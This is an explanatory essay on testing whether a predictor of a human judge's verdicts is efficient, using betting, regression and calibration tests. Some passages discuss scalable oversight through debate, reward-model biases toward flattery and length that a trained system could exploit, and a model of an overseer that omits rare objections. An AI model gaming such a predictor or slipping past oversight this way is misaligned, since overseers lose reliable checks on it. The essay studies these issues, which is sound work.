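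One can make a similar claim about Omar's predictor, with cash in place of the index. Suppose Nadia starts with one dollar and bets against the 70% forecasts on all 1,000 answers, always staking the share of her money that makes it grow fastest. She wins whenever a long answer is approved or a short one rejected, and ends up with

$$\left(\tfrac{8}{7}\right)^{400} \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{100} \left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{300} \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{200} \approx 31 \text{ billion dollars.}$$

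Nadia would typically have multiplied her dollar by a hundred after about 190 answers. The claim that no bettor from some class will do this within the next 1,000 answers can turn out false by a definite date, unlike a claim about the limit. If her account grows, somebody still has to correct the forecasts, because the imaginary bets don't change them.

The following table compares an asset market with a predictor that nobody touches after training, one that an auditor patches, and a logical inductor.

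| | Asset market | Trained predictor | Audited predictor | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who notices errors** | Anyone who can trade | The training process, if the error is in the data and the model can represent the correction | An auditor with a list of groups or tests | Every polynomial-time trader, in effect |
| **What rewards correction** | Trading profit after costs | A lower training error; nothing after training ends | Nothing automatic; someone has to pay for the audit | No outside reward; the algorithm sets prices that deny traders unlimited profit |
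| **What settles the question** | A payout or a later price | Verdicts recorded before training ended | New verdicts on a sample of cases | Proofs, including proofs that link unsettled statements |
| **How fast** | Almost at once in heavily traded shares; perhaps never if nobody can bet against the price | During training, then not until someone retrains the model | At each audit, after a limited number of patches | Eventually, with no useful deadline for any one price |

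## Deciding which human judgement is being predicted

People can check a forecast of Omar's verdict only against what Omar decides, whereas they can check a share price against later prices and payouts. Omar may be wrong, change his mind next week or never look at the answer, so anyone who claims that a predictor of human judgement is efficient has to say which judgement they mean. Whether that judgement deserves any trust is a separate question.

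### The two parts of the error

Let $P$ be the forecast and $J$ the verdict, which is 1 if Omar approves the answer and 0 if he rejects it. Let $T$ be 1 if the answer is actually correct and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$P - T = (P - J) + (J - T).$$

The first bracket is the predictor's error about Omar's verdict, and the second is Omar's error about the answer. If the predictor is efficient about his verdicts, the first bracket averages zero in every group of cases that the reference reasoner can pick out, but the second can still be arbitrarily large.

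Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 answers sound confident and 500 are full of hedges, and that 70% of each kind are correct. Omar approves 70% of the hedged answers, but a confident tone impresses him, so he approves 80% of the confident ones. A predictor that has learned this habit forecasts a 70% chance of approval for hedged answers and 80% for confident ones, and its errors in predicting Omar's approval average zero for both kinds. A colleague who has kept a tally of which answers turned out to be wrong can foresee that the forecasts for confident answers will be ten points too high if anyone reads them as probabilities that the answers are correct.

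Collecting more of Omar's verdicts would not fix this, because the predictor already matches them. If it lowered its forecasts for confident answers to 70%, they would match how often those answers are correct but would be ten points too low as predictions of Omar's verdicts. So no predictor can be efficient about both the verdicts and the truth relative to a reasoner who can foresee the judge's mistakes. Omar himself may not be such a reasoner, because without the colleague's tally he has no way to discover that he overrates confident answers.

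A predictor need not reproduce a person's random mistakes. Suppose Omar instead marks the answers out of 100. He still gives confident ones ten points too many, and his marks also vary from day to day, with a standard deviation of 8, for reasons unrelated to the answer. His mean squared error on confident answers is $10^2 + 8^2 = 164$. A predictor that gets everything right except the daily variation will predict the true quality plus ten, so its mean squared error is 100, which makes it more accurate than Omar. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists this among five ways in which a program that learns only to predict people's answers could outperform them. The ten-point error remains because it is part of what the predictor has learned to predict.

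For some questions the second bracket is zero by definition. One of Cunningham's examples is the meaning of a sentence, which is roughly whatever the average person takes it to mean. Another is content moderation, where companies treat either a majority vote of paid raters or a senior employee's reflective judgement as the correct answer. Similarly, if Omar's firm only wants to know what Omar likes, his verdict is correct by definition. But the bracket may not be zero if the firm uses his approval as a sign of something else, such as whether the answer will solve the customer's problem.

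### Mistakes that repeat

Asking Omar again, or asking five people like him, averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove the ten points if all of them are impressed by confidence. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving (2025) look for a procedure that could cope with errors of this kind. Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding an AI system correctly when people can't efficiently judge what it does. They work on debate, a proposed solution in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides who won.

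In Hilton and Irving's model, a debate is a shortcut through a calculation that consults a person at many points and would take too long to run in full. They think it would be a strong assumption that the calculation gives safe results despite the person's errors. They suggest a weaker one, that the person is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones.

Their protocol then lets one debater decide where the errors are. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total. Whenever the debate depends on the person's answer to one of these, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

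This may make Bob too strong. If ε is 1% and there are a million possible questions, he can overrule 10,000 answers. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai points out that the questions relevant to any one dispute may be a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could overrule all of them. Alice could then rely only on what she can prove without the person's help.

The 1% also depends on which questions one counts. Hilton and Irving distinguish the natural distribution, the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions trained debaters put to them. Omar might be wrong about only 1% of what customers normally ask, but if two systems trained to win debates choose the questions, most of those questions could fall in that 1%. One can observe the induced distribution by watching the debaters, but the natural one may be unknown, and the limit on the person's errors is still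 an assumption for either. Replacing Omar with an efficient predictor of his verdicts wouldn't help, since it would reproduce his wrong answers.

Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment when many questions have no known right answer to compare with the person's. Irving replied that a team with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce a more accurate answer, which gives some idea of how often the ordinary judge is wrong, provided that one knows which distribution to sample from. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lowering it a little. This second option sets ε by how much error the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong, and Irving admits that it isn't amazing.

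The difficulty is worst where no team can settle the matter. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI alignment research involves many tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect that if AI systems take over this research, the results will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the systems aren't trying to sabotage anything.

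### Immediate or reflective judgement

Irving's first reply uses a slower judgement to check a faster one. One could go further and make the slower judgement the target, so that the predictor forecasts what Omar would decide after an hour with the product manual and a call to a specialist, instead of after his usual two minutes.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give several reasons why people's direct answers go wrong. People have cognitive and ethical biases. They lack specialist knowledge, such as the detailed knowledge of medicine and law that may be needed to judge whether an injury counts as medical malpractice. Some questions also require more reasoning than people can manage. Irving and Askell consider defining the right answer as the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time and help in noticing their own biases, which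 philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

The error then has three parts. Suppose that Omar approves 80% of confident answers at first sight and would approve 74% after an hour's work, and that 70% are correct. A perfect forecast of his immediate verdicts overestimates the share of correct answers by ten points, and one of his reflective verdicts overestimates it by four. Predicting the reflective verdicts therefore removes six points of error that no improvement in predicting the immediate ones could remove. Reflection doesn't always help, though, because someone who spends the hour looking for reasons to keep their first opinion will end up more confident but no more accurate.

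Omar's immediate verdict is much easier to check than his reflective one. He gives hundreds of immediate verdicts a week, whereas each reflective verdict takes an hour, so for most answers nobody will ever find out what he would have concluded on reflection. It is also unclear what unlimited reflection would lead to. Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual people, whose moral judgements come from a messy combination of processes in which reasoning plays only a limited part. They also expect disagreements between people to survive it. Even one person might reach different conclusions by different routes. For example, Omar might come to see the whole question as one of liability if he talks to the lawyer before the customer, but not if he talks to the customer first.

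A claim about reflective judgement is testable only if it describes a procedure that someone could carry out, such as "what Omar would decide after one hour, with the manual and one call to a specialist, without seeing the forecast". "What Omar would decide on reflection" doesn't specify a procedure, so two people could accept it while expecting different verdicts.

### An early attempt to predict slow judgements

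Quick judgements are plentiful because people produce them whenever they click on something or press "Like". Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, give the example of a student looking for video lectures. A lecture may seem useful at first glance but turn out to be full of mistakes once the student has spent hours checking its sources. The student would rather have recommendations based on slow judgements, but sites mostly have data on quick ones. Evans and colleagues wanted to find out whether many quick judgements and a few slow ones would be enough to predict other slow ones.

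"Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning" describes a dataset of about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the first, people estimated the probability that a statement such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms" was true, without looking anything up. They answered within 15 seconds, could revise their answer during the next minute, and then had three more minutes to settle on a final one. In the second, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, with time limits of 30, 90 and 360 seconds and access to a search engine.

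The programs then predicted final probabilities they hadn't seen. Always predicting 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138 on the estimation task and 0.137 on the political one. The best program achieved 0.098 and 0.123. When the researchers hid 97% of the slow judgements in the training data, its errors rose only to 0.114 and 0.127. However, the fast and slow judgements in this dataset were too similar to properly test whether fast judgements can make up for a lack of slow ones. If people hardly change their minds in three minutes, a fast judgement is bound to be a good substitute for a slow one.

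Evans and colleagues also describe other problems with their dataset. They had hoped that programs would learn what each person was good at, but they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of the participants were all equally skilled. The best program used other people's judgements of the same question, without using who was answering or what the question was about, so it couldn't have predicted Omar's view of an answer that nobody had read. Language models have improved a lot since 2018, so the scores don't show what a predictor could achieve now.

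Evans and colleagues also scored an imaginary program that was told whether each statement was true and predicted that everyone would judge it correctly with complete confidence. Its errors on the two tasks were 0.216 and 0.242, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people who were right were often unsure. If someone gives a true statement a 60% chance, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, while a prediction of 50% has an error of only 0.01. When the program instead predicted the average probability that people gave to true statements or to false ones, its error fell to about 0.11 on both tasks. The truth of a statement helped to predict people's judgements only when combined with information about how those judgements relate to the truth.

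On the political task, the "truth" was the verdict of professional fact-checkers, which Evans and colleagues call an especially slow judgement by an expert. In practice, $T$ is often the most careful $J$ available.

### Forecasting a researcher's conclusions

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes a small experiment that shows how to test forecasts of slow judgements without making every judgement. Forecasters predicted the conclusions of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books. She took ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, such as that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe. After three minutes on each, she recorded what she expected to believe after more research. The forecasters then predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of work.

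Van Nostrand had six hours and researched eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. The forecasters didn't know beforehand which claims she would research, and each forecaster's pay depended on how much their predictions beat the group's average, so they had a reason to take every claim seriously. The organisers point out that the same design would work if she judged only ten of a hundred claims. This partly addresses the problem of judgements that nobody makes, because the same people forecast the claims she skips under the same incentives.

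The organisers used a logarithmic score, which rises with the probability that a forecast gave to what happened and is zero for a perfect forecast. The average forecast of 19 people, recruited mainly through communities interested in forecasting, scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute forecasts scored about −4, roughly the score for giving it a 5% chance. Paid workers from an online platform did about as badly as Van Nostrand.

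A group of other people predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions much better than she had at the start. They had spent longer on the claims, and much of their advantage may have come from being less certain than she was. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. The organisers estimated that a group forecast cost 20% more than asking her directly.

The evidence is thin, as the organisers say. They call the project an exploration, they added the online workers only after the first part had finished, and eight claims is a very small sample. The two groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for most of the experiment. The online workers also put in less effort, and they didn't know whose judgement they were predicting, which makes this task much harder.

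The experiment also measures only the first bracket, $P - J$. To calculate the value of the forecasts, the organisers assumed that Van Nostrand was unbiased, which sets the average of $J - T$ to zero. To check her consistency, they had her spend three more hours on each of two claims and reconsider the others a week later, and her conclusions hardly changed. But Omar would favour confident answers just as consistently. If Van Nostrand trusted a certain kind of source too much, a good forecaster would have learned to allow for that and earned more by agreeing with her mistakes.

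### Forecasts that change the verdict

Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments before she judged the claims. To avoid influencing her, the organisers had removed all probabilities and opinions, but the facts and sources that remained were the ones the forecasters had found relevant. If those facts swayed her, the forecasters helped to produce the conclusions they were predicting. The organisers acknowledge this risk. She changed none of her conclusions when she later saw the full forecasts, which is mildly reassuring, though she had already made up her mind by then.

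*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the influence can also make the prediction wrong. An unread forecast of Omar's verdict doesn't change anything he does, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too sweeping in saying that such effects occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

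Forecasts also influence share prices, but Noguer i Alonso notes that these forecasts tend to defeat themselves, because traders who act on them correct the price. Price forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) mentions the property website Zillow, whose published estimates of house prices affect sale prices. If a buyer and a seller both start from an estimate, the sale will seem to confirm it. Still, the error can come to light when the house is sold again, or when a company whose shares are overpriced has to report its earnings, whereas there may be no later check on Omar's verdict about an answer.

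Suppose that Omar sees the forecast before he reads the answer. If the forecast is 80%, he skims the answer, and he approves 80% of such answers regardless of their content. If it is 50%, he reads every line and approves half. Suppose also that one predictor always forecasts 80% and another always forecasts 50%. They disagree about every answer, but each is perfectly calibrated when Omar uses it, and nobody could predict whether its forecasts would be too high or too low on average for any kind of answer. Both would therefore pass a test of efficiency that let Omar see the forecasts.

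Milder influence makes errors look smaller than they are. Suppose Omar would approve 60% of some group of answers on his own, but he sees a forecast of 80% and moves halfway towards it. He then approves 70%, so an auditor measures an error of ten points instead of twenty. If the developer retrains the predictor on these verdicts, the next forecast will be 70% and Omar will approve 65%. Over several rounds, the forecasts will approach 60%. But if Omar always matched the forecast, it would stay at 80%. Nobody has a trader's financial reason to point out the error.

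The remedy is to define the target as the verdict Omar gives without seeing the forecast, and to test the predictor on a random sample of answers whose forecasts he hasn't seen. His firm can still show him forecasts the rest of the time, as long as it excludes those verdicts from the test.

### What only the judge can see

Unlike a share whose value is being predicted, a judge has some access to their own mind. Yudkowsky raised this in a dispute with Christiano about how well a model of a person could stand in for that person. In Yudkowsky's (2015) example, a person can look inside ten barrels and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red", and the person is appalled, because red is nothing like white.

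The prediction was reasonable given the data. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, gives a 10/11 chance (about 91%) that the tenth barrel will be like the first nine. If the AI said 91% for many rows of barrels and the tenth barrel was red in 91% of them, its forecasts would be efficient relative to anyone who had only heard the person's answers, but not relative to the person, who can look at the tenth barrel.

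The barrels stand for aspects of a person's values that their other values don't determine. For example, Omar might have approved nine answers refusing late refunds to customers who had forgotten the deadline. A tenth customer missed it because she was at her husband's funeral. The nine verdicts fit both the principle that rules should always be enforced and the principle that they should be enforced only against people who could have kept them. Analysing those verdicts won't reveal which principle Omar holds, but he will know as soon as he reads her letter. A predictor might make a good guess from what most people would feel, but its data still wouldn't include Omar's own view.

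Yudkowsky distinguishes a prediction that is "really actually accurate" from one that is "reasonable given previously observed data". Showing that a predictor is efficient relative to outsiders establishes only the second. He wants to keep people involved because a reasonable prediction can still be inaccurate. He allows that a complete model might be possible if one could examine someone's brain molecule by molecule.

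The judge's advantage has limits. Van Nostrand was far worse than the forecasters at predicting her own conclusions, because after three minutes she hadn't looked into the barrel. People know their own reactions best once they have the case in front of them. Some of what they know is also ordinary information that a better predictor would have. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. They expect this advantage to shrink as models become more capable. Better models will know more about refunds and consumer law, but they still won't know which of two principles Omar holds if nothing he has said or done distinguishes the two.

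### Objections that come once in a hundred rounds

Suppose an AI system rewrites the firm's refund policy in 100 small steps, and after each step it consults a model of Omar instead of Omar himself. At any given step, the real Omar would have a 1% chance of raising a certain objection, perhaps that the policy has become unfair to people who can't use the website. If the model has to produce his single most likely response, it should say "no objection" every time, and it will be right 99% of the time. But if the steps are independent, the chance that Omar would have objected at least once is

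$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The system therefore finishes the process without any objections, though there would probably have been at least one if Omar had been there. Yudkowsky uses a case like this to show that a series of reasonable predictions can lead to disaster if the missing objection was the only thing that would have prevented it.

A model that assigned a 1% chance of an objection to every step would make no foreseeable error. The error comes from turning 1% into "no", which is the same as forecasting 0%. That forecast is one percentage point too low on average, so an auditor who tolerates gaps of five points would pass it, even though it misses an average of one objection per 100 steps.

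The developer could have the model object at random with a probability of 1% at each step. This would reproduce the 63%, but only because we assumed that the steps are independent. If Omar has a 1% chance of disliking the whole project, and would then object at every step, the chance of hearing any objection is only 1%. If he always mentions the website once in every hundred steps, that chance is 100%. The forecast for each step is the same in all three cases, so a predictor that is efficient about single verdicts may be no use for predicting a series of them. The predictor has to forecast the series as a whole, including how Omar's silence so far affects what he will say next.

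Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that if Omar nearly always objects within 100 rounds and hasn't done so by the 99th, a good model should think it very likely that he will object in the last one, so leaving the objection out would be a large error. Yudkowsky grants much of this but thinks a model with partial knowledge of a person might well make this kind of error. There might also be no last round at which the omission becomes obvious, only a gradual decline over a million rounds.

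## Testing a predictor of human judgement

Omar's firm has decided to predict the verdict Omar gives when he has spent two minutes with an answer and has not seen the forecast. The developers claim that their predictor is efficient relative to Nadia, who has read many of Omar's verdicts. They can test the claim as follows.

1. They draw a random sample of answers that Omar hasn't judged yet and that the predictor didn't see in training.
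2. They show Nadia each answer and its forecast. Using whatever else she knows, she writes down "too low", "too high" or "no view".
3. Omar judges the answers without seeing the forecasts or her notes.
4. For each answer on which Nadia took a view, they subtract the forecast from the outcome, and reverse the sign if she wrote "too high". Her score is the average of these numbers.

If the predictor is efficient relative to Nadia, her score will be zero apart from luck. If it still gives every answer a 70% chance, she will write "too low" for long answers and "too high" for short ones, and score about ten percentage points.

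Counting how often she gets the direction right would be misleading, because someone who writes "too low" next to every 70% forecast will be right 70% of the time even if the forecasts are perfect. Step 4 gives that person an average score of zero.

Nadia has to commit to a prediction before Omar judges, because she could easily explain away an error afterwards. The verdicts also have to be new to the predictor, since a model that has memorised old verdicts can repeat them without being able to predict new ones.

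### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Nadia's notes test only the errors she thought of. The developers can also look for errors statistically, using a method that economists have applied to each other's forecasts since the 1960s. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, plotted outcomes against forecasts and fitted a straight line:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta P + v.$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $P$ is the forecast and $v$ is the part of $Y$ that the line does not explain. If the forecasts need no correction, the intercept $\alpha$ is 0 and the slope $\beta$ is 1, which can be tested jointly. If either value differs, $\alpha + \beta P$ is a better forecast than $P$.

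Suppose a new version of the predictor gives half the answers a 90% chance of approval and the other half 50%, and Omar approves 80% of the first half and 60% of the second. The forecasts are right on average, but the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 0.35. The correction turns 90% into 80% and 50% into 60%.

Mincer and Zarnowitz also divided the mean squared error into a part due to bias, a part due to the wrong slope, and a remainder that no straight-line correction can remove:

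$$E[(Y-P)^2] = [E(Y-P)]^2 + (1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(P) + \mathrm{Var}(v).$$

They applied this to forecasts by business economists, banks and magazines for 1953 to 1963, and in most cases rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts needed no correction. One set of forecasts of American national output was too low by about 11 billion dollars on average, and bias accounted for 39% of their squared error. Forecasts of business investment from the same source were nearly unbiased but had a slope of about 0.6, and the error in slope accounted for 44% of their squared error. In each case, a straight-line correction would have removed nearly half of the squared error. But that figure comes from fitting the line to ten or eleven forecasts after the fact. The correction would have helped in later years only if the forecasters had kept making the same mistakes.

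Mincer and Zarnowitz call a forecast "efficient" if its slope is 1, which is a much weaker property than epistemic efficiency. Their regression uses only the forecast, so it can't detect an error that depends on anything else. To test what Nadia knows, one adds it to the regression:

$$Y - P = a + bP + cz + v.$$

If $z$ is +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones, $c$ should be zero for an efficient predictor. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) simulates an outcome that depends on its own previous value and on a second variable. The forecaster makes the best possible use of the previous value but ignores the second variable. The forecasts pass the basic test but fail once the regression includes the second variable.

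The slope is also hard to estimate if the forecasts barely vary. In *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025), the forecasts vary less at longer horizons, and the fitted line departs from the ideal one at those horizons. If every forecast is 70%, one can't estimate a slope and can only check the average error, overall and within groups.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, introduced a test that needs no outcomes. Suppose the predictor makes one forecast, $P_1$, after reading half of an answer and another, $P_2$, after reading all of it. If both are the best estimates from the information available at the time, then

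$$E(P_2 - P_1 \mid I_1) = 0,$$

where $I_1$ is what was known at the first forecast. So nobody with that information can foresee which way the forecast will move, and earlier revisions shouldn't predict later ones. Nordhaus checked this for forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, which is the pattern one would see if forecasters took in news too slowly.

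Checking for predictable revisions is useful for reflective judgements, which take too long to collect in large numbers. The developers can run the check on thousands of forecasts of what Omar would decide after an hour's thought, even if he spends that hour on only a few of the questions. But passing proves little, because a predictor that always outputs 50% also passes, since it never revises its forecasts.

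### How many verdicts a test needs

Even if the forecasts are right, Omar will approve slightly more or fewer answers than predicted, by luck. A test at 5% significance raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no error. A test with 80% power detects an error of a given size four times out of five. To achieve both for a yes-or-no verdict with an approval rate near one half, the number of cases has to be

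$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the size of the average error. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the power, and 0.25 is the variance of a verdict that could equally well go either way. A five-point error takes 784 cases and a one-point error takes 19,600.

With 784 verdicts, the average error has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance will move it by more than 3.5 points only 5% of the time. If the true error is five points, the measured error will exceed 3.5 points about 80% of the time.

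At two minutes each, 784 verdicts take Omar 26 hours, and 19,600 take him about four months of full-time work. At an hour each, 19,600 would take about ten years. This is one reason to ask for a mark instead of a verdict where possible. If Omar's marks out of 100 vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 8, about 500 are enough to detect an average error of one point.

The 784 answers must all come from cases where the error occurs. If the forecasts are five points too high only for answers about tax law, which make up 1% of all answers, a random sample would need 78,400 answers to include 784 about tax law. Collecting only answers about tax law takes less work.

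Testing forecasts near 0% or 100% takes fewer cases. Omar objects at one step in a hundred, so the model of him that always predicts "no objection" is off by one percentage point. But a single objection refutes a forecast of 0%, and if the steps are independent, the developers have an 80% chance of seeing one within about 160 steps.

All of this assumes that the verdicts are independent. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, gives an extreme example of dependence. An urn contains 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, the right forecast for every toss is a 60% chance of heads, but either all ten will land heads or none will, so the ten tosses contain no more information than one.

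Omar's verdicts are less extreme, but his mood on a given day may affect all the verdicts he gives that day. If he judges 20 answers a day and verdicts from the same day have a correlation of 0.05, the developers need about 1,530 verdicts instead of 784. They would also do better to spread the test over several months, in case something affects his verdicts for a whole week, such as his manager telling him to be strict.

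### Searching through many hypotheses

Suppose the predictor has no foreseeable errors, and an analyst tests whether its errors depend on each of 20 features of an answer. At 5% significance, one feature on average will seem to matter. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the analyst tests all 190 pairs of features, they should expect about 9.5 false discoveries on average.

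False discoveries remain a problem even when some of the hypothesized errors are real. Suppose that 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, the sample gives each true one an 80% chance of detection, and the false positive rate is 5%. The analyst can expect to find about eight of the true hypotheses, but also 4.5 of the 90 false ones, so more than a third of the discoveries will be wrong.

One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 190, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The sample needed to find a five-point error then rises from 784 to about 2,000, so testing 190 times as many hypotheses requires only about 2.5 times the sample. Another remedy is to search freely in one set of verdicts, choose the most promising hypothesis, and test only that one on a new set. This works even if the analyst has lost count of how many hypotheses they tried.

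Checking the results after every verdict and stopping as soon as they look significant also produces false discoveries, because each check is another chance for luck to look like a real effect. A test based on betting avoids this problem. Suppose Nadia starts with one dollar, can't go into debt, and bets against the forecasts at the odds they imply. If the forecasts are efficient relative to her, her chance of reaching 20 dollars is at most one in twenty, however long she bets. The developers can therefore watch her account and stop whenever they like. If every forecast is 50% and she correctly believes that each answer has a 55% chance of approval, she should stake a tenth of her money on approval each time, and will typically reach 20 dollars after about 600 answers.

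### Changing one feature at a time

A regression can show that errors are larger for long answers without showing that length causes them, since long answers may also be about harder questions. Developers can test whether a feature causes errors by changing it and keeping the rest of the answer the same. When a model scores or compares answers, the obvious features to test are length, the order in which the model reads the answers, and flattery of the reader.

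To test the effect of flattery, the developers add a compliment to the customer to a random half of the answers, then compare how it changes the forecasts and Omar's verdicts. If the compliment raises the average forecast by eight points but Omar's approval by only two, anyone who has seen the experiment can foresee that forecasts for flattering answers will be six points too high compared with the others. If Omar's approval also rises by eight points, the predictor has made no new error about his verdicts, though his firm may want flattery to influence him less. Detecting a difference of five points between the two halves takes about 1,570 answers in each.

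The developers can test for the effect of length in the same way, by adding padding instead of compliments. To see the effect of order, suppose the predictor gives answer A a 60% chance of beating answer B when it reads A first, and 50% when it reads B first. If order doesn't affect Omar's judgement, the developers can remove its effect by averaging the two predictions, which gives 55%. But Omar may also favour whichever answer he reads first, so the developers should show him pairs in both orders before making this correction.

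If the predictor consistently overrates flattering answers by six points, subtracting six points from their scores is enough to correct the error. With many overlapping features, multicalibration would make such corrections systematically. A correction that works on ordinary answers may stop working once someone trains a system to get high scores from the predictor.

### When the judge is inconsistent

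A predictor can disagree with Omar often and still have no foreseeable errors. Suppose he has a 90% chance of approving each answer in one half of a set and a 10% chance of approving each answer in the other half, depending on his mood. If he judged every answer twice on different days, his two verdicts would match 82% of the time. The best possible predictor would guess his verdict correctly 90% of the time and have a mean squared error of 0.09. Someone who expected 100% agreement might spend months trying to remove the unavoidable 10% of errors.

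It therefore helps to have Omar judge a few hundred answers twice, some weeks apart. If his two judgements match 82% of the time and the predictor matches his judgements 89% of the time, there may be little left to improve.

The predictor can still make avoidable errors when Omar's verdicts are inconsistent. If it outputs 100% for the answers he usually approves and 0% for the rest, anyone who has seen his repeated verdicts can foresee that its forecasts will be ten points too extreme. The forecasts might be correct about his settled opinion, but the claim was about his verdicts.

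### When the predictor has a different loss

A loss is the rule that sets the penalty for each error. The best forecast under squared error is the average outcome, but the best forecast under other losses can differ. A predictor's forecasts can therefore be too high on average because its developers intended them to be.

Suppose they train a predictor of Omar's marks so that an underestimate is penalized three times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. The best forecast is then the mark that Omar has a 75% chance of staying below. If his marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, this is 5.4 marks above his average. A Mincer–Zarnowitz test will detect this bias, but the bias doesn't show that the predictor has missed something about Omar.

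*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that even a slightly asymmetric loss can make rational forecasters fail the usual tests of rationality. Many economists had found biases in surveys of forecasters and concluded that the forecasters were irrational, but the tests have little ability to distinguish irrationality from asymmetric loss. Elliott and colleagues also calculate how much asymmetry would produce the same test result as a given amount of inefficiency.

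*Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005) works backwards from the observed forecasts to the loss that would make them rational. For Omar's marks, one could start by counting how often his mark is below the forecast. If this happens 75% of the time for every kind of answer, a loss that penalises underestimates three times as heavily as overestimates explains the bias. If it happens 85% of the time for confident answers and 65% of the time for hedged ones, no single loss of this kind explains both. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023) describes research showing that the results of such tests are sensitive to which groups one compares.

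Under the frequency version, the predictor is still inefficient relative to anyone who knows about the 5.4 marks, because they can foresee the direction of its average error and correct it by subtraction. Reward models trained on comparisons need similar caution, because their scores are usually meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 3 isn't too high or too low until someone converts it into a probability, such as the chance that Omar prefers this answer to another.

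### The joint hypothesis problem

Tests of market efficiency have a more general form of this difficulty. Suppose shares in small companies earn 3% a year more than shares in large ones. Traders may persistently undervalue small companies, or the extra 3% may be the ordinary return on shares that are riskier in a way investors dislike. Every test of market efficiency assumes some theory of the ordinary return, so the data can only reject the combination of efficiency and that theory. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

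*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* describes biased forecasts in the same terms, as evidence against the combination of rational expectations and symmetric loss. A test of Omar's predictor also relies on several assumptions:

- the recorded verdicts are the ones the predictor was supposed to predict;
- the predictor was supposed to output the average outcome;
- the test cases belong to the domain of the claim;
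- Nadia knew what she used before Omar gave his verdicts.

If the developers train the predictor on the verdicts Omar reaches after an hour and then test it on his two-minute verdicts, its forecasts for confident answers may be six points too low even if it predicts the one-hour verdicts perfectly.

The developers are better placed than economists, however, because they can check most of these assumptions separately. They can look up the training loss and have Omar spend an hour on some of the disputed answers. An economist can't rerun the market with investors who don't mind risk to see how they would price a share.

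### Why a rational forecaster may look miscalibrated

Psychologists often test whether people are overconfident by comparing their confidence with how often they are right. Dorst argues that this test is less informative than it seems, because even perfectly rational people will often fail it.

Dorst imagines Bianca, who can read from the markings on a coin exactly how likely it is to land heads. In simulations, she sees many series of coins with chances between 50% and 100%, and she states the chance for each coin. Across all the series, she is perfectly calibrated. But in series where 60% of the coins landed heads, her average confidence was 72.7%, and in series where 90% did, it was 77%. She looks overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, although she made no mistakes. A series with few heads usually contains more coins with a low chance of heads, and her confidence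 reflects that, but it also involves some bad luck that she can't foresee.

Dorst then gave 200 Americans 20 pairs of large cities each and asked which city in each pair had more inhabitants. On the questions that most people found hard, they were 75% confident on average but only 45% correct. On the easy ones they were 85% confident and 92% correct. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect and often treat it as a sign of irrationality. A simulation of Bianca with the same success rates showed some of the same pattern, so part of the effect should be expected from a rational person. But the real participants were less well calibrated than she was, so luck and selection don't explain all of it.

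The developers should therefore sort answers by features that Nadia could see beforehand, such as length, rather than by how well the predictor did on them. If they check calibration on the answers the predictor got most wrong, they will find it overconfident however good it is. If Omar's approval rate in the whole test is surprisingly low, they should also simulate how a perfect predictor would have scored before they call this one overconfident.

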